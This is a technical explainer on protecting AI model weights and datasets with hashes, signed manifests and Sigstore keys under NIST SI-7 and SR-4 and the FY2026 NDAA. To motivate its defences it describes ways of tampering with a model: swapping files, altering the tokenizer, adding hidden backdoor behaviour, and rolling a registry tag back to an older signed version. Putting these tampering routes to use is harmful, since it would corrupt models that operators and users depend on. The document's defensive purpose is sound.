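# Hashing and signing AI model weights and datasets under NIST integrity and provenance controls

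## Weight files, datasets and the federal controls that apply to them

Hashing and signing are cryptographic methods for checking files. A hash shows whether a file has changed since it was last measured, and a signature shows who vouched for it. Software publishers have used both for decades. They also work for artificial intelligence because trained models and their data are stored as files. Anyone who can replace those files can change how the model behaves. US federal agencies and the armed forces judge the security of their systems against a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its controls SI-7, on integrity, and SR-4, on provenance, fit model and data files well, although NIST wrote them for systems in general.

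Suppose a defence programme wants a language model to help maintenance crews search repair manuals. Its engineers download an open-weight model, one that its developer lets anyone download and run. They fine-tune it by training it a little further on the programme's own manuals and repair logs. The programme then seeks authorisation to operate, the formal permission a federal system needs before use.

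Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which developers usually split across many files. Nobody can tell by reading the numbers in a weight file whether they are the right ones, and a swapped file may well load and produce normal answers. A dataset snapshot is a copy of a dataset frozen at one moment. The repair logs grow every week, so the snapshot preserves the version the engineers trained on.

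Someone could alter, swap or corrupt these files at several points before anyone in the programme computes a hash:

1. In the developer's storage. An intruder or an insider can replace a weight file before the public ever sees it.
2. During the download. An engineer can pick a near-identical name from the wrong account, and an interrupted transfer can leave a file cut short.
3. On the way to the programme's own network. The files often travel through an intermediate machine or a removable drive, and each of these holds a copy that somebody could overwrite.
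4. In conversion. Engineers often rewrite weights in another format, or at lower numerical precision, to suit their hardware. This changes the bytes for a good reason, so the developer's published hash no longer matches the file in use.
5. In the training data. Many people can edit the repair logs until someone freezes a copy.
6. After fine-tuning. The result is a new set of weights that no outsider has seen, so the programme has to supply the first hash itself.

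If the programme first hashes the finished model when it reaches the production server, later checks will not detect a file substituted before then, because the reference hash will have been computed from the substituted file.

### Digests and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. The same bytes always give the same digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, normally written as 64 characters using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The table shows the SHA-256 digests of a five-letter word and of the same word with one byte changed.

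| Text | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824` |
| Hello | `185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969` |

In the standard text encoding, a small h and a capital H differ by a single bit. The two digests agree in only 3 of their 64 positions, and two unrelated strings would agree in about four by chance. Flipping any single bit in a 140-gigabyte weight file likewise makes its digest unrecognisable. A mismatch therefore gives no information about the size or cause of a change, which could be a dropped network packet or deliberate sabotage.

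There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must have the same digest. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by brute force would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is computationally infeasible, and nobody has published a pair. In practice, people treat a matching digest as proof that two files are identical.

The check is weakest in how the person running it gets the reference digest. If the developer posts the digest on the same web page as the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both, and the check will pass.

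A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Usually, the signer's software computes the file's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, a short value distributed with the file. The recipient computes the digest again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check succeeds only if the bytes are exactly the ones signed and the signature came from the matching private key. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key.

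The recipient still has to know whose public key it is, and a bad file can carry a valid signature. For the maintenance model, a valid signature from the developer would show that the file had not changed during the download or the move onto the programme's network. It would not rule out tampering in the developer's storage before signing. Conversion and fine-tuning both change the bytes, so the developer's signature would no longer verify and the programme would have to sign the new files itself.

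### The control catalogue and authorisation to operate

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of controls, which are individual safeguards or practices such as limiting who may log in or keeping an audit record. No organisation applies all of them. NIST considers both a control's functionality, which is the strength of its mechanism, and its assurance, which is the measure of confidence in that mechanism. For a weight file, the hash function provides the functionality, and assurance comes from evidence that somebody runs the hash check on the right files and acts when a digest does not match.

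A baseline is a starting selection of controls from the catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A system is low-impact if a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause limited harm, moderate-impact if the harm would be serious, and high-impact if it would be severe or catastrophic. Military systems take their starting selection from CNSSI 1253, which draws on the same catalogue but uses a separate rating for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In either case, the organisation then tailors the selection by adding, removing or adjusting controls.

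Control enhancements are numbered additions that strengthen a base control. SI-7(5), for example, adds an automated response to integrity violations on top of SI-7. Many controls also contain organisation-defined parameters, which are blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, leaves the scanning frequency blank. In an outline for AI systems, NIST (2026) proposed scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its own risk assessment.

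Under SI-7, an organisation uses integrity verification tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. It also decides in advance what to do when a tool finds one.

SR-4 requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for its systems, their components and the associated data. Provenance is the record of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes.

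SI-7 and SR-4 both leave it to the organisation to specify which items to protect. A programme that lists its operating system and applications but omits the weights could pass an SI-7 assessment without hashing any weight files. SP 800-53B includes SI-7 in the moderate and high baselines but leaves SR-4 out of all three (low, moderate and high). A civilian agency with a moderate-impact system therefore starts with integrity checking, but gets records of origin only if it chooses to add them.

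The authorising official, a senior official, decides whether the system may run. Assessors test the controls and report the gaps, and the official then either accepts the remaining risk and grants an authorisation to operate, or turns the system down. This process is part of NIST's Risk Management Framework, which NIST designed to be technology neutral so that organisations can apply it to any information system without modification. AI systems have no separate authorisation process. The official sees evidence about the controls but rarely sees the files themselves. If nobody selected SR-4 or named the weights under SI-7, the official may authorise the system without learning where the model came from.

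An overlay is a ready-made set of tailored controls, enhancements, parameter values and guidance for one kind of system. Its writers usually derive it from a baseline, but NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* also allows them to build one independently. Any community of interest can write an overlay, whether for cloud computing, weapons systems or health care, and use it to specify how a control applies to a particular technology. Weight files lack this guidance, and an overlay could provide it by naming them in the blank under SI-7 and adding SR-4 where the baseline leaves it out.

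### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has been working on such overlays since 2025 and published a concept paper on 14 August of that year, under the project name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The project page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings among the components the overlays will address. NIST proposes five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and controls for AI developers.

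NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the project builds on SP 800-53 because many organisations already apply it and know how to plan and assess its controls, and because AI systems depend on the same computing infrastructure as other systems. Extending the existing catalogue means agencies don't need a second one. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations can take as much or as little as suits them.

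The fullest text so far is an annotated outline that NIST prepared for a workshop on 14 January 2026. NIST planned five reports under the number NISTIR 8605. The first explains the method, and the others cover predictive AI (volume A), generative AI (B), developers (C) and agents (D). The outline covers only the method and predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. Its two example workflows are predicting equipment failures from sensor readings and screening job applicants.

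In its draft, NIST assumed a moderate-impact system whose owner has already put the moderate baseline in place. It asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption. NIST matched each attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in the catalogue, identified which controls the moderate baseline already includes, and tailored the chosen controls to the use case.

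The outline has tailored text for only 11 controls and enhancements, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It proposes another 48 for inclusion but gives only their titles. The entries closest to hashing and provenance are all in this second group: SI-7, SI-7(5), SR-4 and SR-11, which covers component authenticity and is aimed at counterfeits. A moderate-impact system already has SI-7, so most of the value of including it would come from the missing guidance on applying it to weights. Listing SR-4 by title alone is more useful than listing SI-7 that way, because it would add a control that the baseline omits.

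Some of the finished text comes close to addressing hashing. The entry on baseline configuration, CM-2, suggests that organisations treat models, data and pipeline configurations, and model configuration artefacts as part of the system's documented configuration. (A baseline configuration is the agreed record of how a system is set up, and is unrelated to the three control baselines.) The entry on impact analysis, CM-4, warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". An organisation can hardly document which model it runs, or notice a minor change to it, without something like a digest. But the outline does not specify which files to hash, how often, or what reference to compare the hashes with.

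The maintenance model would be covered even later. It is a language model, so it falls under generative AI in volume B, which follows the volume on predictive AI.

NIST's dates have slipped more than once. The agency first aimed for a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the first two reports to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive draft that summer and the draft on agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the project page still had the January outline and no draft of NISTIR 8605.

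The main change on the page since then is the project's name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and on 20 October NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. Earlier documents keep their old titles. Because of the order, federal agencies now write "SI" for super intelligence, which can be confused with the "SI" in SI-7, where it stands for System and Information Integrity, the control family that includes SI-7.

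On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the attack taxonomy, focused on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. The January outline cites attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition, so some of those references may need revision before the first overlay appears. In mid-November NIST was still reviewing comments on the *Cyber AI Profile*, a broader companion document that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A programme seeking authorisation now has to tailor the controls for weights and datasets itself, and persuade its authorising official that the result is adequate.

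### What the 2026 defence authorisation act requires

Congress also addresses military AI systems in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which took effect on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework explicitly covers source code, the numerical parameters of the trained system "including model weights", the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

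The risks that Congress requires the framework to address include supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), adversarial tampering, and the theft or exposure of systems and data. The department must draw on existing references as far as feasible, and the section cites the NIST SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53. The department must also build the framework as an extension of its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its programme for checking contractors' security. The strictest requirements, for the most capable AI systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

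The statute does not mention hashes or signatures. Its reference to NIST's series makes SI-7 and SR-4 obvious candidates for the tampering and supply-chain parts, but this is an inference, and the department could meet the statute in other ways. Congress also left the department room to require less, since the Secretary must weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits and tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does.

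The requirements will reach companies through procurement rules. Congress told the Secretary to amend the defence acquisition regulations, or take similar action, so that "covered entities" follow the framework's best practices. A covered entity is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such systems under a contract or other agreement with the department. This would include a contractor that fine-tunes the maintenance model, but not the developer who posted the original weights for anyone to download and has no agreement with the department. That developer is best placed to sign the original weights but may have no duty to do so, and the programme will have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

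Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only an update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Section 1512 concerns the department's own conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it orders a department-wide policy on AI security and governance, covering risks that include data poisoning and unauthorised access. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* puts the deadline for that policy at 180 days. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* also calls for a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026.

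Section 1532 also limits which weights a programme may download. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, the section bars the department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for instance for research and evaluation. Since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name, the name on a download page is weak evidence of origin. A digest identifies the bytes but not their history. To show that it has complied with the ban, a programme therefore needs a record of where the weights came from and which earlier model they were derived from.

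## Hashing a model and the OpenSSF Model Signing format

An open-weight model usually comes as a directory of files. Alongside the weights, a configuration file sets the model's structure, such as its number of layers. Because the model works only with numbers, software splits text into short pieces, and a tokenizer file lists these pieces with a number for each. The model's behaviour depends on all of these files. If an attacker swaps the numbers for "open" and "close" in the tokenizer file, the maintenance model will read a question about opening a valve as one about closing it, even though the weights are unchanged.

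Google (2025) lists other ways to attack a model: slight changes to the weights, changes to the model's structure that add hidden behaviour for particular inputs, and malicious code that is planted in the saved file and can run when someone loads the model.

Publishing a separate digest or signature for each file would expose a changed file, but as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out, users could still mix and match signed files. An attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid. Deleting a file would not make any check fail, because no check would run on it. An added file would have no digest to compare with, and some loading software reads optional files, such as chat templates, whenever it finds them.

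A manifest closes these gaps. It lists files with the digest of each, and the developer signs it as one unit. Red Hat's engineers signed the whole directory of a small IBM Granite model and verified it. When they deleted the configuration file and checked again, verification failed with a signature mismatch.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing a model in this way. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. They released version 1.0 of their software, a library and a command-line tool, in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explained in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a large model is rarely the team that deploys it, and that public model hubs did not show whether an uploaded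 model matched the one produced by training.

In June 2025 the group turned the signature format into a specification so that other tools could read and write the same files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature, kept separate from the model, that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Developers can therefore sign a model without repackaging or altering it.

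The first stable version, 1.0, had a serious bug. According to *Releases* from Sigstore, the open-source signing project that hosts the code, the command-line tool could report that verification had passed, and exit with a success code, even when the signature check had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. Automated pipelines usually check only the exit code, so a team that relied on the 1.0 tool should verify its models again. The details below are for version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025.

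### Building the manifest

Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents how the software hashes a model, and Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* shows the code that then signs it. The whole process has six steps:

1. Walk the directory. The software visits every file under the model's directory. If it finds a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to a file stored elsewhere, it stops with an error unless the user has chosen to allow links.
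2. Leave out the excluded files. By default these are only the files that the version-control system Git uses for its own records. The user can name others, and excluding a directory excludes everything in it. The command-line tool also skips the signature file, which cannot contain its own digest.
3. Hash what remains. The software computes one digest for each file or, if the user prefers, one for each shard. A shard here is a stretch of a single file, 1 GB long by default. The default hash function is SHA-256, and the alternatives are BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, neither of which NIST has approved.
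4. Sort the entries by path. Two computers may list the same directory in different orders, and sorting gives both the same result.
5. Combine the digests. The software joins them in sorted order and hashes the joined bytes, which gives one root digest for the whole model.
6. Sign. The software puts the root digest and the full list into a statement and signs the statement.

The download tool from Hugging Face, the largest public host of open-weight models, keeps each file in a central store and fills the model's directory with symbolic links to those files. An engineer who tries to sign that directory will get an error unless they allow symbolic links, which makes the software follow the links and hash the files they point to.

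Exclusions need more care, because the signature does not protect excluded files. Excluding a README is harmless, but if the signer excludes a Python file that the model needs, anyone could change that file and verification would still pass. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has included the list of excluded paths, and the software skips those paths during verification, so the signer decides which files the recipient's check ignores. The recipient should read the list before relying on a pass. Version 1.1.0 also introduced an option to ignore files that are in the directory but not in the manifest. Verification with this option on cannot detect added files.

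### An example with three files

This example uses a toy model of three files, each containing a single letter and no line break. The table gives their SHA-256 digests in sorted order.

| Path | Content | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | a | `ca978112ca1bbdcafac231b39a23dc4da786eff8147c4e72b9807785afee48bb` |
| model.safetensors | b | `3e23e8160039594a33894f6564e1b1348bbd7a0088d42c4acb73eeaed59c009d` |
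| tokenizer.json | c | `2e7d2c03a9507ae265ecf5b5356885a53393a2029d241394997265a1a25aefc6` |

Each digest is 32 bytes long, so the three joined together make 96 bytes. The root digest is the SHA-256 digest of those 96 bytes:

root = SHA-256(digest of config.json ‖ digest of model.safetensors ‖ digest of tokenizer.json)

The sign ‖ means "followed by". If an attacker edits the weights, the middle 32 bytes change, and so does the root. Deleting the tokenizer leaves 64 bytes to hash, and adding a fourth file makes 128. Swapping the contents of the configuration and the tokenizer keeps the same three digests but reorders them, which also changes the root.

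Renaming a file can leave the root digest unchanged. If the attacker renames tokenizer.json to tokenizer.bak, loading software can no longer find the file, but the digests and their order stay the same. Because the root covers only digests, it stays the same too. Software that compares only root digests would miss the change, but checking the signed list would reveal it because the list includes the paths.

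### Inside the signature file

The signature is a separate text file, called model.sig by default, with three layers. The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. A statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which contains the claim. The main fields for the toy model are as follows.

| Field | Content |
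|---|---|
| Subject | Name of the model's directory, and the root digest |
| Predicate type | An identifier for version 1.0 of the model-signing predicate |
| Predicate, hashing settings | Whole files, SHA-256, links not allowed, excluded paths |
| Predicate, list of resources | Three paths, each with its hash algorithm and digest |

Published accounts differ on what the subject of an OMS signature is. The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subjects as a list of file paths and digests. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by project contributor ralphbean, describes the subject as the model's root hash.

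ralphbean is right about the current format. The overview in Sigstore's *model_signing*, which covers version 1.1.1, describes a custom predicate that contains the model's components. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (Li, 2025) describes the same layout in a walk-through of the code. In that code, the verifying software takes the list of resources from the predicate, compares it with the files, and then checks the overall digest.

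The README's wording is probably left over from before version 1.0, when the developers experimented with both designs. Maruseac's code change *Add in-toto format as hash of shard hashes* made the subject a hash of all the individual hashes and moved those hashes elsewhere in the statement. The developers changed the payload format again in version 0.3.0, the last test series before 1.0. Some organisations had already put experimental 0.2 signatures into production, and version 1.0.1 restored support for verifying them, so a recipient may still encounter an older layout.

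Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each subject is a single artifact, and software matches subjects purely by digest. If a statement listed the model's files as subjects, other software could read it as separate claims about separate files, which would bring back the mix-and-match problem. A root digest identifies the model as a whole, so someone who later tests the maintenance model can sign a test report with the same root digest as its subject, and a reader can match the report to the model.

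A signing envelope, in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), keeps the statement and its signature in one file. Before signing, the software puts a label in front of the statement that gives its type and length. It then signs the label and statement together, so nobody can pass the signature off as belonging to another kind of document.

The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material the recipient's software needs to check the signature. Depending on how the developer signed, this may be a public key, a certificate chain, or a certificate with an entry from a public log. An attacker can put any key in the bundle, so the recipient still has to learn from another source which key or identity to expect.

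To verify a model, the software opens the bundle, checks the signature on the envelope, reads the hashing settings, hashes the model again and compares the results with the signed list. VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts*, a guide for software builders, separates three checks: that the signature is authentic, that it belongs to this artifact's digest, and that the recipient accepts the signer. A valid signature from an unknown signer passes the first two checks but should fail the third.

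### What the annotations can hold

In principle, an OMS signature can carry annotations as well as a list of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues included an optional section for "custom, domain-specific fields", such as training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance details, but noted that support was still to come. The signing functions in version 1.1.1 have no setting for annotations, and the README leaves model card information (the standard description that developers publish with a model) for later. A signature made with that version therefore covers only a set of files.

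In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean argues against expanding the predicate to hold information that fits better in a separate attestation, which is a signed statement about a file. Attestations accumulate as a model moves from its developer to a hub and then to a company's security team. If the model's signature covered the file containing them, adding an attestation for a security scan would break the signature. But if they are kept separate, anyone can delete one and the model's signature will still verify. In ralphbean's view, recipients should therefore refuse any model that lacks the attestations they require.

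This seems the better design for a federal programme, because different organisations supply the records at different times. Neither design would ensure that the metadata is true. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes an approach in which the recipient first decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature, and trusts that identity less if the claim turns out to be false.

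### How long hashing takes

Hashing is the slowest part of both signing and verifying because the software has to read every byte. A recent processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 GB per second on one stream, so a 140 GB model with 70 billion weights takes about 70 seconds if the disk can read that fast.

SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and several processor cores can't share one computation. Sharding gets around this by treating the 140 GB as 140 separate pieces of 1 GB. Eight workers at 2 GB/s each could then hash 16 GB per second. The disk sets the other limit:

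time = size ÷ (number of workers × hashing speed, or disk speed, whichever is lower)

The table applies this to the 140 GB model, with typical disk speeds.

| Where the files are | Read speed | One stream | Eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 0.2 GB/s | 700 s | 700 s at best |
| Older (SATA) solid-state drive | 0.5 GB/s | 280 s | 280 s |
| Fast (NVMe) solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 70 s | 20 s |
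| Already in memory | over 16 GB/s | 70 s | 9 s |

Sharding does not speed up hashing on the two slower disks. On a hard disk, extra workers can slow hashing down, because the read head has to move between locations. Sigstore's documentation suggests using a single worker when hashing with BLAKE3 from a hard disk. BLAKE3 can spread one file over several cores by itself, so the software ignores the sharding option when a user selects BLAKE3.

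These times are calculated, and real times will vary. The developers ran benchmarks before choosing 1 GB shards and 1 MB reads, but their release notes don't include any timings.

Sharding also saves less time than the table suggests, because the default mode already hashes several whole files at once. Red Hat reported in April 2025 that Hugging Face recommended splitting weights into files of around 20 GB. At that size the model has seven files, and seven workers hashing 2 GB/s each would finish in 10 seconds if the disk could supply 14 GB/s. Sharding across eight workers would save about one second. The saving is large only when most of the weights are in one file, as they may be in a team's own storage.

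Sharding lengthens the manifest from seven entries to 140. At roughly 150 bytes an entry, this adds about 20 kilobytes, which is negligible beside the weights.

### Why "the same model" has no single digest

The same files can have different root digests, depending on the hashing settings. Hashing in shards instead of whole files changes the root digest, as does choosing BLAKE3 or excluding the README. A root digest copied into a spreadsheet is therefore of little use without the settings used to compute it. The OMS statement includes these settings, and since version 0.3.1 the verifying software has been able to detect and apply them automatically.

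Engineers also change the files themselves for ordinary reasons. The table lists common changes, all of which produce new digests, and ways to check the results.

| Operation | Effect on the weights | How someone could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-splitting into more or fewer files | None | Load both versions and compare the numbers |
| Converting to another file format | None, if the precision stays the same | Load both versions and compare the numbers |
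| Quantization | Rounds each number to fewer bits | Repeat it with the same software and settings, then compare digests |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the numbers through further training | No simple check, because repeated training rarely gives the same bytes |

Quantizing the 140 GB model to 4 bits per weight shrinks it to about 35 GB and usually makes it faster. Its answers will mostly be close to the original's, but none of its weight files will match. Small text files can also change by accident. Git on Windows may convert the line endings in a configuration file during a download, which is enough to make verification fail.

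For many purposes, most of these results could still be called the same model, but a digest only shows whether the bytes match. It doesn't show why they differ, so an attacker could pass off a substituted file as a conversion.

The programme should therefore verify the developer's signature before converting the model, convert it on a machine the programme controls, and hash and sign the output immediately. It should also record the old root digest beside the new one, since a signature on the converted files does not by itself link them to the originals. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is an individual proposal and not a standard, treats quantization as a separate stage of a model's lifecycle with its own verification procedure.

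Hashing individual tensors, the named blocks of numbers in a weight file, could remove some of the mismatches. Sigstore's documentation mentions this as a possible future feature, mainly to save time on very large models. Tensor digests would also stay the same when a model is re-split into different files, because each tensor keeps its name and numbers. Quantization or fine-tuning would still change the digests.

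### Names, branches and commits

A programme also has to specify which model to download. If it gives only a name, the weights it gets can change. On a hub such as Hugging Face, the name identifies a repository, and a branch within it, usually called main, points to the latest version. The developer, or an intruder with the developer's password, can change what the branch contains at any time. Two servers set up from the same instructions a week apart may therefore run different weights without either showing an error.

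SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a widely used framework for software supply-chain security, distinguishes an artifact's cryptographic hash, which always refers to the same content, from mutable locators such as a package name or web address. Tags are also mutable, even when they look like version numbers, because a repository's owner can move a tag to different files.

A Git commit is a much better reference. Its identifier is a hash of the repository's files and earlier history, so requesting a commit returns either those files or an error. Weight files are too large for Git to store directly, so the repository holds a short pointer file for each one, containing its SHA-256 digest, and the Git LFS extension downloads the real file. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to fetch the large files before verifying, because the software would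 otherwise hash the pointers and report a mismatch.

Pinning to a commit still leaves two gaps. Git normally computes commit identifiers with SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. If deliberate tampering is a concern, a programme should also record a SHA-256 root digest. The second gap is that the pin covers only one repository. Some configuration files name Python code in another repository, which the loading software fetches separately, and that code needs its own pin.

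Organisations often keep approved models in a registry built for container images, the packages used to ship server software. There too, a tag such as "latest" can be reassigned to a different model, so a digest is needed to identify exact content. ralphbean recommends attaching signatures and attestations to the model as separate items, so that adding one does not change the model's digest in the registry. The examples in securesign's *Model Transparency*, the README of a separately maintained version of the signing software, sign and verify a model by its "latest" tag. This works, but the result applies only to the model the tag pointed to at the time.

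A signed model still needs a pinned digest. Suppose the developer of the maintenance model fixes a flaw and signs a second version. An intruder who controls the registry then moves the tag back to the first version, which still has the developer's valid signature. A server that checks only the signature will load the flawed model. If the programme has pinned the second version's digest, the server will reject the first version because its digest doesn't match.

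A pinned system doesn't receive corrections automatically. Someone has to notice the developer's new version, test it and change the pin. The catalogue already requires something close to this for federal systems, since CM-4 calls for an analysis of each change before it is made. The organization can then record the digest in the configuration it documents under CM-2, where an assessor can compare it with the files on the server.

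## Who signs: keys, certificates and Sigstore

A pinned digest identifies the files a server should load, but somebody at the programme first has to decide that those are the right files. The developer's signature helps with that decision only if the programme can link the signing key to the developer and be confident that nobody else has it.

OMS leaves key management to the signer. The options Maruseac and colleagues list are bare keys, self-signed certificates, an organisation's own certificate authority, and public or private Sigstore. A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to a name, and a certificate authority issues certificates to others. Signers can also keep the key in a hardware device.

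| Signing method | What the recipient must already trust | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | That this public key belongs to the developer | Sign as the developer until every recipient stops accepting the key |
| Self-signed certificate | That this certificate belongs to the developer | The same as with a bare key |
| Organisation's own certificate authority | The authority's root certificate, and its checks on who gets a certificate | Sign as the certificate's owner until recipients learn that the authority has revoked it |
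| Key held in hardware | The key or certificate, as in the rows above | Sign while able to reach the device, but not copy the key |
| Public Sigstore | Sigstore's certificate authority and time records, and the signer's login provider | With the temporary key, sign for about ten minutes; with the login, sign until the owner regains the account |
| Private Sigstore | The same services, run by the organisation itself | The same as with public Sigstore, but only where recipients trust the private services |

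### Keys that last for years

A bare key is the simplest option. The developer makes a key pair once and gives recipients the public key through a channel that an attacker is unlikely to control, such as a contract or a meeting. Many teams keep the private key on a build server so that releases can go out automatically. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that anyone who breaks into that server can then sign whatever they like, and every recipient's software will accept it.

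Bare keys also make it hard to recover from key theft. According to Red Hat, the bundle for a model signed this way holds only the public key as verification material, with no record of when the developer signed. A signature that a thief makes today looks like one the developer made last year. Once the theft is discovered, recipients can't rely on any of the key's signatures unless they recorded the model's digest beforehand.

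Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the key offline and replacing it from time to time. SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive documents from sources, keeps its release key offline with trusted signers. In September 2026, its team announced that a new key would replace the 2021 one in early 2027. Replacing a key helps only if recipients' software stops accepting the old one. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a flaw in the verification library sigstore-go, which did not check whether a signature was made while a long-lived key was valid. Until version 1.2.1 fixed this, someone holding an expired key could still make signatures that passed verification.

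A self-signed certificate adds a name and validity dates to a bare key, but the signer chose the name, so the certificate alone does not prove who the signer is. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

An organisation that runs its own certificate authority can have hundreds of signers while recipients need only one root certificate. If a signer's key is stolen, the organisation can revoke that signer's certificate alone. The recipient's software has to learn of the revocation separately, because an OMS bundle of this kind contains only the certificate chain. The bundle also doesn't show whether the owner signed before the revocation or a thief signed afterwards.

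The authority's own key is more valuable to a thief, who could use it to issue certificates in anyone's name. Recipients would then have to stop trusting the whole authority, which can be slow. In October 2026 the maintainers of the Go programming language blocked eight certificate authority keys over security concerns they did not disclose. The Hacker News reported in *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) that the block reaches an application only when someone rebuilds it with the updated version of Go.

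Some recipients avoid relying on an authority by accepting only one certificate, but they then have to keep up with routine replacements. When Microsoft (2026) changed the signing certificate for its .NET packages on 23 September, it told customers who check the certificate's fingerprint to add the new one as soon as possible.

A smart card or hardware security module protects the private key from copying. The signer's software sends data to the device through a standard interface called PKCS#11, and the device returns a signature without releasing the key. An intruder on the signing machine may still be able to use the device to sign a bad model. Cutting off the intruder's access stops new signatures but does not invalidate those already made. The recipient usually can't tell from a signature whether the key was in hardware, so a programme that requires hardware keys should say so in the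 contract.

### How Sigstore signs

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by making a new key for each signing and then deleting it. The documentation for Fulcio, its certificate authority, says this is because users struggle to keep private keys safe for years and because revocation doesn't scale. Sigstore calls this method "keyless", and it is the default in the OMS software.

Sigstore summarises the signer's part as a login, a temporary key, a certificate, a signature and a log entry. With the deletion of the key and the recipient's later check, there are seven steps:

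1. Log in. The signer logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a login token in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). Sigstore explains that the token contains an email address or service account or, for an automated build, information about the workflow that ran it.
2. Make a temporary key pair. The signer's software holds the private key in memory and does not save it to disk.
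3. Get a certificate. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the identity to the key for about ten minutes. It also publishes the certificate in a public log.
4. Sign. The software signs the OMS statement with the temporary private key.
5. Record the time. The software sends the signature to Rekor, a public log of signing events, which adds a time and publishes an entry. A timestamp authority, a service that signs the current time together with a digest of whatever it receives, can supply the time instead.
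6. Delete the private key. The certificate, the signature and the record of the time go into the bundle that travels with the model.
7. Verify later. The recipient's software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature matches the files, and that the recorded time falls within the certificate's ten minutes. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the recipient expects.

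The OMS software finishes hashing before it starts signing, so a large model on a slow disk does not use up the ten minutes.

Suppose Fulcio issues a certificate that is valid from 09:00 to 09:10, and Rekor records the signature at 09:01. A recipient can verify the model three years later, because the certificate was valid when the developer signed. If an intruder copied the temporary key from memory and used it the next day, Rekor would record a time after the certificate had expired, and verification of the intruder's signature would fail.

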